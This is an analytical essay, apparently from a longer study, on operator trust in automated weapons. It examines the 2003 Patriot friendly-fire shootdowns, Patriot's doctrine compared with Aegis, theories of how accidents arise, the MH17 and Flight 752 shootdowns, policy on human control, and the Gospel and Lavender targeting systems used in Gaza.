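Much of the public information about these false tracks comes from *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a television journalist embedded with the Patriot battalion that later shot White down. In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs saw soldiers in the battalion's operations centre watching what appeared on their screens as an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, which built Patriot, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had almost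 fired on a Navy F-18.

The false tracks kept appearing, and Riggs puts the total for the war in the hundreds. Soldiers said they had seen nothing like them before Kuwait, and they struggled to tell false missiles from real ones. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise on them. Another Army Patriot unit, in Jordan, had met the same problem before the invasion, but the Army later conceded in an internal presentation that the information had not reached units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. In the 1991 Dhahran case, by contrast, a warning from Israel had reached the programmers.

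According to *Machine Failing*, when several Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses interfered and produced false ballistic trajectories, or "ghost tracks".

Some simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. A radar works out distance from the delay between its pulse and the echo:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Each microsecond of error in the delay therefore shifts the apparent distance by 150 metres. If one radar picks up an aircraft's echo of another radar's pulse and treats it as its own, it will measure the wrong delay and show the aircraft in the wrong place. If the two radars' timing also drifts apart by seven microseconds every second, the aircraft will seem to move at about 1,050 metres a second, roughly three times the speed of sound and about as fast as the missiles the crews expected. The drift figure is invented, and real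 radars have ways of rejecting other radars' signals, but the example shows that a slow jet could produce a very fast track.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. *Machine Failing* relies partly on a 2004 paper by the physicist Ted Postol. The paper's title includes the phrase "an informed guess". Hawley also attributes the false track in White's case to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

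### The F/A-18

Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the Army should have stood the system down after it shot down the Tornado, until the Army knew the cause. That would have saved White, but it would also have left troops exposed to ballistic missiles when intelligence officers were predicting attacks with chemical warheads.

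Some units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers in standby, a compromise meant to prevent any launch until somebody had taken a "second look" (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). In standby, Patriot still treated qualifying tracks as targets but could not fire at them. Once the launchers were returned to ready, nothing else prevented it from firing. Crews usually did this because a threatening track had appeared, so the order to ready the launchers sounded like preparation but was in practice an order to fire.

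Shortly after midnight on 2 April, White was near Karbala, on the invasion route to Baghdad. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on a summary by U.S. Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target.

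According to Riggs's sources, the display at the second battery, Echo Battery, showed a launch point in Iraq, an impact point at the battery's own position, and an indication that several batteries were tracking the missile. The track did not look like any of the false tracks the crew had seen before.

The tactical director, the officer controlling the fight from the battalion's command post, then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that this officer wanted only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the tactical director either did not know or forgot under pressure, and they fired two missiles. The crew could have opened a page of data showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but no one checked it before the launch.

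According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. This does not match Hawley's account of the officer's intention, but both could be true, because the order led to the launch whatever the officer meant by it.

The two accounts also differ on what the crew fired at. Central Command says they mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley thinks they fired at a false track with no missile behind it, and that the interceptor's seeker switched on near the predicted meeting point and found the F/A-18 instead. The ghost-track theory would partly reconcile the accounts, because an echo from White's jet could have created a track somewhere else. The difference matters for the remedy because tighter criteria might help a computer that mislabels a real aircraft, but would not help much against a false track that looks exactly like a missile.

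About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's crew also saw the other F/A-18 in White's flight change on their screen from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but they were further back and had more time, so their officers waited to examine the flight data, and the crew did not fire.

### Which failures came from crowding

The number of aircraft over Iraq explains some links in these accidents much better than others.

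| Link in the accident | Incident | Role of density or volume |
|---|---|---|
| Broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Tornado | Indirect: one flight could trigger the error, but more flights meant more chances |
| Transponder failure without a warning | Tornado | Indirect, for the same reason |
| Missing communications and IFF codes | Tornado | None: the equipment had not arrived |
| Radar lock by a battery whose position pilots did not know | F-16 | Indirect: pilots and batteries shared a crowded area |
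| False ballistic-missile tracks | F/A-18 | Direct, if nearby radars interfered with one another |
| Launch when launchers returned to ready | F/A-18 | None: a single false track was enough |

The clearest case of Patriot operating in denser conditions than it was designed for involved its own radars, with no contribution from the enemy. The Army had placed the batteries close together to protect its troops, which may have caused false missiles to appear on their screens.

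In each shootdown, the crew acted on one alarming track and had too little time to assess it. Neither case looks like the overloaded queue described earlier.

IFF problems are also a less convincing common cause of the three incidents than some accounts suggest. *Machine Failing* puts Patriot's difficulties with IFF at the centre of all three. The Defense Science Board did find that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had resolved to fix it. But the British board established that the battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working when the battery fired on the Tornado, and that the fault was in the aircraft. In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley is right that the track was false, there was no transponder at the track's position to answer.

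### Two of eleven or three of twelve

Published figures for Patriot's friendly-fire rate in the war are 18% and 25%. Hawley's 18% is based on 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* reports 25%, or 3 of 12, which includes the F-16 incident.

No Patriot battery fired in that incident, so 2 of 11 is the better measure of how often a launch went wrong. The figure of 3 of 12 combines launches with one dangerous encounter. A consistent count of dangerous encounters would also have to include Alpha Battery's decision not to fire, the near miss in Kuwait, and every other time a battery locked on to a friendly jet, and no such count exists.

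Both percentages are unreliable estimates of how Patriot would perform in another war. If the 11 engagements were independent trials, a 95% confidence interval for the first figure would run from about 2% to 52%. But the Tornado shootdown changed how crews used the system, so the engagements were not independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley received the question by e-mail and was not surprised by the friendly-fire incidents that had prompted it. He then led a study of how the Army had reached the point where such incidents could happen.

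His account begins with the 1991 Gulf War. The Army came home very pleased with Patriot, then grew complacent and came to trust automatic mode more than was warranted. Even then, there had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Crews' trust also rested on Patriot's reputation against Scuds, which was disputed, whereas the experimenters in the laboratory studies knew how accurate their aids were.

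According to Hawley, the Army reduced both the experience and the training of its crews after the war. He adds in his 2007 study that units tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, both in the battery's control shelter and at the battalion's command post. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training for its "rote drills", and thought Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Such drills could make a crew very good at the routine without giving it any practice in questioning how the system had classified a target.

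The Army had evidence from a series of operational tests that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not include this information. *Machine Failing* cites a similar finding about the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

Hawley's third complaint, that automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement, helps explain the standby arrangement. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a setting in which the system did all the calculations but fired only with permission. They had no suitable setting, so they relied on keeping the launchers on standby, which failed the first time it was needed. The Army later added a proper control for requiring permission.

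Hawley had warned the Army in 1992. While working on an automation project for the air-defence community, he read the existing research on people who supervise automated systems and concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept relying on automatic mode. He raised this with the people developing the system and its training, without result, so he set it out in a paper. A version was first published after the shootdowns, as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF [Operation Iraqi Freedom]".

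Hawley is recalling praise for his own paper, and "everything" is too strong. Research on human attention could hardly have predicted interference between radars or communications equipment stuck in transit. Hawley says that his field is good at predicting the kinds of error that will occur but very weak at predicting when they will occur and how many there will be. But the core of the diagnosis does not depend on his account. The Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and the British board found that the Army had trained them to engage early.

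### Automation bias, time and information

Hawley's study named automation bias as a main contributor to both shootdowns. The two cases support this to different degrees.

The Patriot crew had little evidence against the system's label. The object was flying towards them and did not respond to identification queries, and they had no data link to anyone who knew that two Tornados were returning. This was mostly machine error, since a careful operator could easily have agreed with the label.

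The crew's training still contributed to the shootdown. The Ministry of Defence summary says that ZG710 would probably have been reclassified if the crew had delayed firing, because its flight path was changing. Waiting would have given the computer new data, even if the crew had nothing to add. It would also have been frightening, since a real anti-radiation missile would have been flying at their own radar. The British board found that the crew had not been trained on false alarms or on the weapons Iraq was likely to use. A crew with that training might have used more of the minute they had. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures.

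*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators probably would not have made a substantial difference, because they would have had so little time and information to override the system. This is probably right for the Tornado. It is less clear for the F/A-18, because operators could have seen the contradicting data by pressing one button, and officers at Alpha Battery did look at their own data.

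A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, quoted by Brookings, treats the F/A-18 shootdown as a simple case of over-trust in which the operator approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the official investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, though the public summary gave no details.

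The Patriot crews did not trust their screens blindly. They had seen false missiles on them for weeks, and their battalion commander had angrily demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. If Riggs's figure of hundreds of false tracks is even roughly right, crews must have declined to act on nearly all of them, although some may have disappeared on their own or posed no threat.

On 2 April, the crews were persuaded that the missile was real because their systems seemed to confirm one another. According to The Washington Post, Central Command found that the two batteries and the command centre had grown "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Checking one radar against another is normally good practice, and it had exposed NORAD's false alarm in 1979 within a minute, but it fails when the sensors share a source of error. If nearby radars were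 together creating the false tracks, matching reports from two batteries were weak evidence that the missile existed, but nobody had told the crews that.

The launch may have resulted from confusion about the system's mode rather than trust in its label. On Hawley's account, the tactical director had not yet decided to fire and misunderstood what the order would do. The most reasonable reading is that over-trust contributed to the alarm, the shared false evidence made the alarm convincing, and the standby arrangement led to a launch before the decision had been made. With another minute, Echo Battery would quite possibly have done what Alpha Battery did.

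No reconstruction can be very certain because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Investigators had nothing like the Vincennes's tapes to check people's memories against.

The Army's board of inquiry nevertheless recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not ending the engagement after the launch, when there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley objected that this was hindsight bias, and that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained and encouraged them to do. He is largely right. The board judged a few seconds of missile flight knowing what the missile was about to hit, while the officer had several mistaken confirmations and an order that had just had an unexpected effect. Alpha Battery shows that checking was possible, but only for a crew with more time. Central Command's spokeswoman later said that no disciplinary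 action was warranted, and White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want any.

The day after the shootdown, Echo Battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. According to Riggs's sources, the tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The officers were right, but they had little more evidence than the night before, and if one of the 15 had been a real missile, they would probably have let it through.

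## After 2003: repairs, policies and rival explanations

Echo Battery's officers chose to hold their fire on the day after the F/A-18 shootdown because they no longer trusted their screens. According to Hawley, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, responded to the shootdown by barring crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the shot. Echo Battery still had the authority to fire on its own a day later, so the order either took some time to reach the batteries or made an exception for one that had lost contact.

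### What the repairs cost

By asking for approval, a crew could get information it lacked. A controller might have known that two Tornados were on their way back to Kuwait, or noticed that no other kind of sensor showed a missile near Karbala. But a call takes time, and in 30 seconds a Scud covers about 50 kilometres, while a jet flying at 300 metres a second covers 9. Hawley judged that ballistic missiles often left too little time to ask, so the order in effect "took Patriot out of the fight".

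The Army fired no more Patriots in that war, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so nobody learned how much the order would have weakened missile defense. If the order had applied from the first day, it might have saved all three aircrew, but it might also have let some ballistic missiles through. That trade-off became more favorable as the Iraqi army collapsed. The Air Force still held the authority in 2017, when Hawley was writing, and against an enemy with hundreds of missiles the same rule could lead to heavy losses.

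The Army added another layer of oversight to engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. Hawley doesn't say how long the oversight or the queries take, but both use up the same short window. If, for example, a crew has 50 seconds and spends 15 looking up a track's speed and altitude and 20 consulting battalion headquarters, it has 15 seconds left to decide. A crew that starts with 30 seconds would not have time for both checks.

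Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. He was much less impressed by the training. Courses were not substantially longer, and most of the new material was simply added to an old curriculum. Under the Army's ordinary personnel rules, operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Drills had made them "brittle in the same sense that the system's control algorithms are brittle", so they could handle few cases they had not practised. During tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

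Hawley gives no figures for those tests, and he was not a neutral judge, because he had been urging the Army to train differently for decades. His complaint is still plausible. Someone can learn to open a page of data in an afternoon, but knowing which of 20 tracks deserves the 15 seconds takes experience, and the Army had changed little about how crews gained it.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

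Kahn and colleagues compared Patriot and Aegis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They found that the Army and the Navy used the systems very differently, even though the two can do much the same things. This suggests that automation alone does not determine how far crews trust a system.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks | By hand, or in a single automatic mode | By hand, or with separate rules for IFF queries, identities and false tracks, which crews can switch on one at a time |
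| Firing only with approval | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM", which picks out threats for sailors to engage |
| Firing unless someone stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Sailors should make the decisions, and can identify tracks by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Staffing | Two operators in the battery's shelter | Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors |
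| Training | Critics described "rote drills" | A 1991 manual warned that equipment could fail and called training a never-ending process |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army built in a bias towards the machine and the Navy a bias towards people. They also report that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and that an operator confirmed the wrong label. For those crews, learned habits mattered more than which mode the system was in.

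The evidence on the Navy is weaker. It comes partly from a manual published three years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. The manual cannot show how the Navy had trained that crew, and it may reflect lessons from the accident. Its rule about assuming that silent contacts were enemies also encouraged little scepticism. Not everyone in an important position on the Vincennes's air-defence team was qualified for it.

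Aegis had not made a correct identification in the Vincennes case, although Kahn and colleagues treat it as a case of people ignoring one. The two services' accident records are also too short to rank them. The comparison does show that a service still has to choose its doctrine and staffing when it buys an automated system.

### Normal accidents

Scholars disagree about what causes such failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow blamed the technology. Some systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and some are also tightly coupled, so that one failure spreads before anyone can step in. *Machine Failing* explains that Perrow thought accidents were unavoidable in systems with both properties, because no organisation can fully meet the demands of both. Tight coupling calls for central control because small mishaps escalate quickly, while complexity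 calls for people on the spot who understand the system and are free to act.

Testing cannot solve the problem either, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. An army can test 60 Patriot batteries one at a time in 60 trials, but they form 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs, not counting groups of three or the aircraft flying between them. Most of those pairs will be too far apart to matter, but the testers do not know in advance which ones will matter.

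If Perrow was right, accidents should come from surprising combinations of parts that work well enough separately, and some should come from the safeguards themselves. The F/A-18 shootdown fits this well, because radars that worked well alone probably produced the false track together, and a safeguard then led to the launch. Hawley also calls the 2003 incidents normal accidents in Perrow's sense.

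The Dhahran and Tornado incidents are poor examples of unforeseen failure. The project office knew about the timing fault two weeks before the Scud hit Dhahran, and a restart of about a minute would have removed the error. Testers had also found, before the Tornado was shot down, that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

A more general weakness is that the theory treats accidents as "unavoidable" but doesn't predict how often they will happen. It is consistent with one accident a year or one a century, and a commander choosing between operating modes needs to know which to expect. Perrow's idea is more useful as advice to loosen the coupling. The Air Force's approval rule did that, but it added a delay of seconds.

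### High-reliability organisations

Air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers' flight decks are also complex and dangerous, yet they have kept accidents rare. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whose work Hawley draws on, call them high-reliability organisations. Their members study small failures before these become large ones, defer to whoever knows most about a problem regardless of rank, and stay wary of equipment that has been working well. On this view, accidents are avoidable and result from how an organisation trains, listens and learns.

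If this explanation is right, units with the same equipment should have different records, and serious accidents should follow ignored warnings. The Patriot force of 2003 fits that description, because warnings from tests and from Jordan did not reach its crews. Bode and Watts cite an account that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units still did not qualify as high-reliability organisations.

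*Machine Failing* argues that a better culture could not have prevented the Dhahran failure. This conclusion seems hasty, because asking the batteries how long they ran their computers is exactly the habit that Weick and Sutcliffe recommend.

The Vincennes is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the Navy ran both the cruiser and the carriers. A defender could reply that reliability belongs to particular communities within a service. Hawley supports this, noting that several of these communities had to create subcultures often at odds with their parent organisations. But if a unit stops counting as reliable whenever it has an accident, the theory becomes very hard to refute.

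Combat may also be a harder setting than the ones these researchers usually studied, where safety competed with fewer other goals. The freedom they value in experienced operators can also contribute to accidents. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. According to *Machine Failing*, its captain did not understand some of the automated steering functions and had got used to running the system in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards.

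### Late feedback from operators

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote *Machine Failing*, thinks both theories start too late, because Perrow and the reliability researchers concentrate on organisations that already have the equipment. Ding looks at how they bought it. Under the "waterfall" method, officials write detailed requirements, contractors build to them, and operators try out the result near the end, when changing the basic design is expensive. Displays turn out to be confusing, programmers fail to foresee how units will use the system, and known faults go unfixed because nobody wants to reopen the design.

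Aegis is the best example. Matt Jaffe, the engineer who wanted an indicator showing how fast altitude was changing, recalled that RCA sent its software requirements to the Navy for review and then got one meeting of a few hours. Government auditors also criticised the ship's tests, in which crews could predict roughly where and when a threat would appear and what type it would be. They published this three weeks after the shootdown but had finished their interviews months before it, so hindsight does not explain the criticism.

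Ding's account implies that accidents should involve predictable faults with a long history, and that software should be safer when users help to shape it early. He tests the second point with a success. In August 2021 the U.S. Air Force planned the evacuation of Kabul with software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, whose programmers worked closely with users. The operation's 2,627 flights were more than the planning tool could handle, and it began to fail. Within 12 hours the team made several fixes, guided by people in the air operations centre.

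This is a real case of a system recovering after a battle-like surge pushed it past its design limits. But it is only one case, and the software scheduled flights, so nobody had to decide in seconds whether to shoot. Ding acknowledges that one mission does not prove safety over years of use. Quick changes also carry risks, such as the incomplete clock correction that Skeel blamed for Dhahran.

Jaffe's story also counts partly against Ding's argument. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, so RCA had an experienced operator's opinion in the 1970s, early enough to act on it, but his boss overruled him. Early feedback helps only if someone has the authority and a reason to accept it. The false tracks over Iraq also fit Ding's argument poorly, and Ding concedes that developers would have struggled to discover them.

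### A minimal role for the operator

Bode and Watts make the most radical argument. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems from around the world and studied a handful of shootdowns in detail. They found that militaries had mostly added automation step by step, usually because an upgrade promised a faster response. Each step was easy to justify, but together they left operators with a role that is both "minimal" and "impossibly complex". Operators watch for hours while the machine does the work, then have seconds to judge a process they took no part in and may not understand.

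Several short-range guns and missile systems in the catalogue can detect and engage a target in about six seconds. Bode and Watts also argue that militaries have come to regard such supervision as normal without openly deciding it was acceptable, and that "human error" then becomes a convenient explanation when something goes wrong.

If this account is right, we would expect even well-trained crews to fail in unusual cases, and the operators to be blamed. The loss of the Tornado is consistent with the first expectation, since the Patriot crew had so little time and information. The Army board's wish to reprimand the tactical director after the F/A-18 shootdown is consistent with operators being blamed.

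Alpha Battery is a counterexample, because it had the same automation but its crew checked the data and held fire. The human errors aboard the Vincennes do not fit well either. Bode and Watts also include an upgrade that gave operators more control. A new infrared camera on Crotale, a French short-range missile system, lets operators see whether a radar contact is an aircraft or a toy drone.

Bode and Watts studied shootdowns, so they could not learn how often operators had prevented a mistaken one. Nobody seems to have counted these cases. Their evidence therefore shows that supervision can become meaningless, but not how often it does.

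One proposal is that operators must understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to question its output. These requirements are sensible when a battery has a minute to decide, but nobody can question the output for an individual target in six seconds. The decisions that matter are therefore whether to switch on automatic mode, where, and for how long.

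### MH17 and Flight 752

Two later shootdowns provide a further test of these explanations because they involved other countries' crews and equipment. In both cases, the official findings contain much more about the missile than about what its operators saw.

A missile from a Buk, a Soviet-designed air-defence system, destroyed **Malaysia Airlines Flight 17** over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Bode and Watts summarise the investigators' findings that the Buk had come from Russia and fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Russia denies involvement. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence and acquitted a fourth, but nobody has tried the launcher's crew.

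The rest is mostly inference. A Buk battery normally has a vehicle with a large search radar, a command vehicle, and one or more launching vehicles. This launcher seems to have operated alone. Its crew could probably see that something was flying at 33,000 feet, but had no link to civilian air traffic control. Experts quoted by Bode and Watts think the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. That is a reasonable guess, because more than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down in the region in the previous four weeks, and the crew may not have realised that airliners were still flying overhead.

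Nobody has established which mode the Buk was in, or whether it gave the airliner any label that the crew could have trusted too much, so MH17 is not usable evidence of automation bias. Perrow's theory does not help much, because the crew had too few parts of the system, not too many. Bode and Watts are right that the operators had little information to judge with, but the cause was a missing radar and command post, not a gradual build-up of automation. The high-reliability account fits rather trivially, because whoever sent a lone launcher under a busy airway had none of the habits that Weick and Sutcliffe describe.

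**Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752** left Tehran early on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq. An Iranian Tor-M1 short-range air-defence system shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days, then blamed human error. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors, and had about ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

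Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign its radar, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. It also found that the operator had fired without the permission his orders required. Canada and Ukraine criticised the investigation as incomplete, and the responsible state was in effect investigating itself. The misalignment still matters because it would have put an airliner leaving the airport in the wrong place on the display, and checking the display more carefully would not have revealed the error.

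Here too the operating mode is uncertain. Bode and Watts infer that the Tor was in manual mode, because an airliner and a cruise missile fly so differently that the software should not have confused them. A wrong bearing would not have changed the airliner's speed or altitude, which supports their inference. If they are right, a person misidentified the airliner. The network had repeatedly warned crews that cruise missiles were coming, and the operator probably saw what he had been told to expect, as the sailors on the Vincennes had.

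Flight 752 fits the high-reliability account best, since someone skipped a routine alignment and someone fired without permission. Perrow could fairly point out that a misaligned radar, a failed communications link and a false warning combined within seconds. The short decision time supports Bode and Watts, but Iran's rules required a human decision at a higher level, and one man bypassed it. More automation might have helped, such as a lock that prevented launch until the crew had aligned the radar. Ding's theory would predict the lack of such a safeguard, though nobody has published evidence about how the Tor's designers handled the problem.

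The four explanations are mostly compatible because they describe different stages. Procurement determines what the display shows, and organisations choose who operates it. Complexity produces unexpected events, and automation determines how many seconds operators have to respond. The high-reliability account covers the most cases, partly because investigators can find some bad habit after almost any accident. Ding's question about known faults is probably the easiest to act on to prevent the next accident, since an army can list those faults before a war.

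### What the policies require

American rules have long required human control over such weapons without specifying how much. Bode and Watts cite a 1987 law that allows missile defences to use lethal force only by "affirmative human decision". The law may not cover Patriot, because its wording, a legacy of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, concerns missiles in the early phases of flight. Hawley describes a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered "a warm body at the system's control station" enough to meet it.

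Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is more detailed. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though what is appropriate depends on the case. It also calls for realistic testing, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and training in a system's limits, each of which would have helped in 2003. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis fit that description. The exemption has good military reasons, but it means that the systems whose operators have the least time skip an extra review.

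The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, mentions automation bias by name. States that endorse it should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they are less prone to the bias. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but it is not legally binding. Skitka's experiment with student crews also suggested that training is only a modest remedy. The declaration's main advantage is that it covers decision-support software as well as weapons.

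A possible treaty has been under discussion in Geneva for more than a decade. The December 2025 draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) would have states ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life. Commanders and operators would have to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, through realistic simulations, training and instructions. States would also take measures against unintended bias, including bias in data sets. Article 36, a campaign group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, welcomed the rules on human control in an earlier draft because they combined an obligation with a prohibition. But it objected to a definition that might cover only weapons with every function in a single physical unit. Such a definition might exclude targeting systems, because the software that picks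 a target may be hundreds of miles from the aircraft that strikes it.

The draft has not been adopted. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that a conference of the treaty's member states agreed in November 2026 only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The legal status of the instrument that states are now to work out remains unsettled.

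None of these policies limits how quickly commanders can require operators to process targets. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and the UN expert group's 2023 report recommended limiting the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation when necessary. These limits could indirectly reduce the number of targets. But the 2025 draft's measures on testing, training and bias set no maximum number of targets per operator and no minimum time for checking each one. A commander could still show that the system had been tested, the display was clear and the operators had training certificates, even if they received far more tracks than they could properly check.

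A minimum review time would be unworkable against a salvo of missiles, but much easier to apply to a list of buildings.

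## 2023 to 2025: machine-generated target lists in Gaza and a friendly-fire loss in the Red Sea

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel chose many of its targets in Gaza from lists that software helped compile. Israeli officers and the military they served in give very different accounts of how carefully analysts checked those lists.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israeli intelligence had long kept a "target bank" of precise locations. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted, describes how analysts filled it by hand. They needed at least two independent sources for each target, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts could add 50 targets a year in Gaza this way, while the new system generated 100 a day.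 That is about 730 times the old rate, and the number of people able to check targets cannot have grown nearly as fast.

Kohavi was praising Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that proposes structures such as tunnels and buried rocket launchers as targets. It combines estimates from hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. Gospel produces coordinates, which an analyst vets before a senior officer adds them to the target bank.

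+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the Lavender software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then looked for those characteristics in most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100. According to Dwoskin, sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones could raise a person's score.

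Neither system is purely rule-based, because both learn patterns from data. But someone still has to choose the score at which a person becomes a suspect, and that cut-off is a fixed rule. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, and that the number depended on "where you set the bar". On days when targets ran out, officers lowered the threshold for attacks. At times they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then listed police officers and civil defence workers.

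### What 90% accuracy meant

According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that the software was right about their links to Hamas 90% of the time. If that held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were not militants.

A sample of several hundred gives a reasonable estimate, with a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points for 300 people. The bigger problem is that the estimate applies only to the threshold in use when the analysts took the sample. For example, if 20,000 people scored above a strict threshold and 90% of them were militants, and a looser threshold added 17,000 people, 60% of whom were militants, the accuracy of the whole list would fall to 76%. The number of people wrongly marked would rise from 2,000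 to 8,800. +972 Magazine does not report which threshold the sample tested.

The sample may also have missed a common kind of mistake. B. said that most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Lavender could then correctly classify the phone's registered owner as a Hamas member, while the bomb hit the home of the man now carrying the phone.

### How long the reviews took

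B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. The officers believed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so they took any woman on the list to be a mistake. The check could not catch a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked. Fortune (2024) noted that the article named none of its sources and that it could not verify their accounts.

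Israel's military, the IDF (2024), rejects this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its procedures require an analyst to examine each target independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike. In a reply to The Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

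That last denial is hard to accept, because three people familiar with Lavender described its scores to Dwoskin, and +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander explained how his unit ranked people and set a threshold. The denial about reviews is harder to judge. The IDF's account of what its rules require and the officers' account of what they did could both be accurate if units broke the rules or someone had relaxed them.

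According to an IDF statement in NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*, the goal for Gospel is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A high match rate would be a poor measure of success, because analysts who approved every recommendation would also produce one.

Dwoskin's investigation offers some support to each side. Vetting a recommendation from either system took between three minutes and five hours. For Lavender, the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male.

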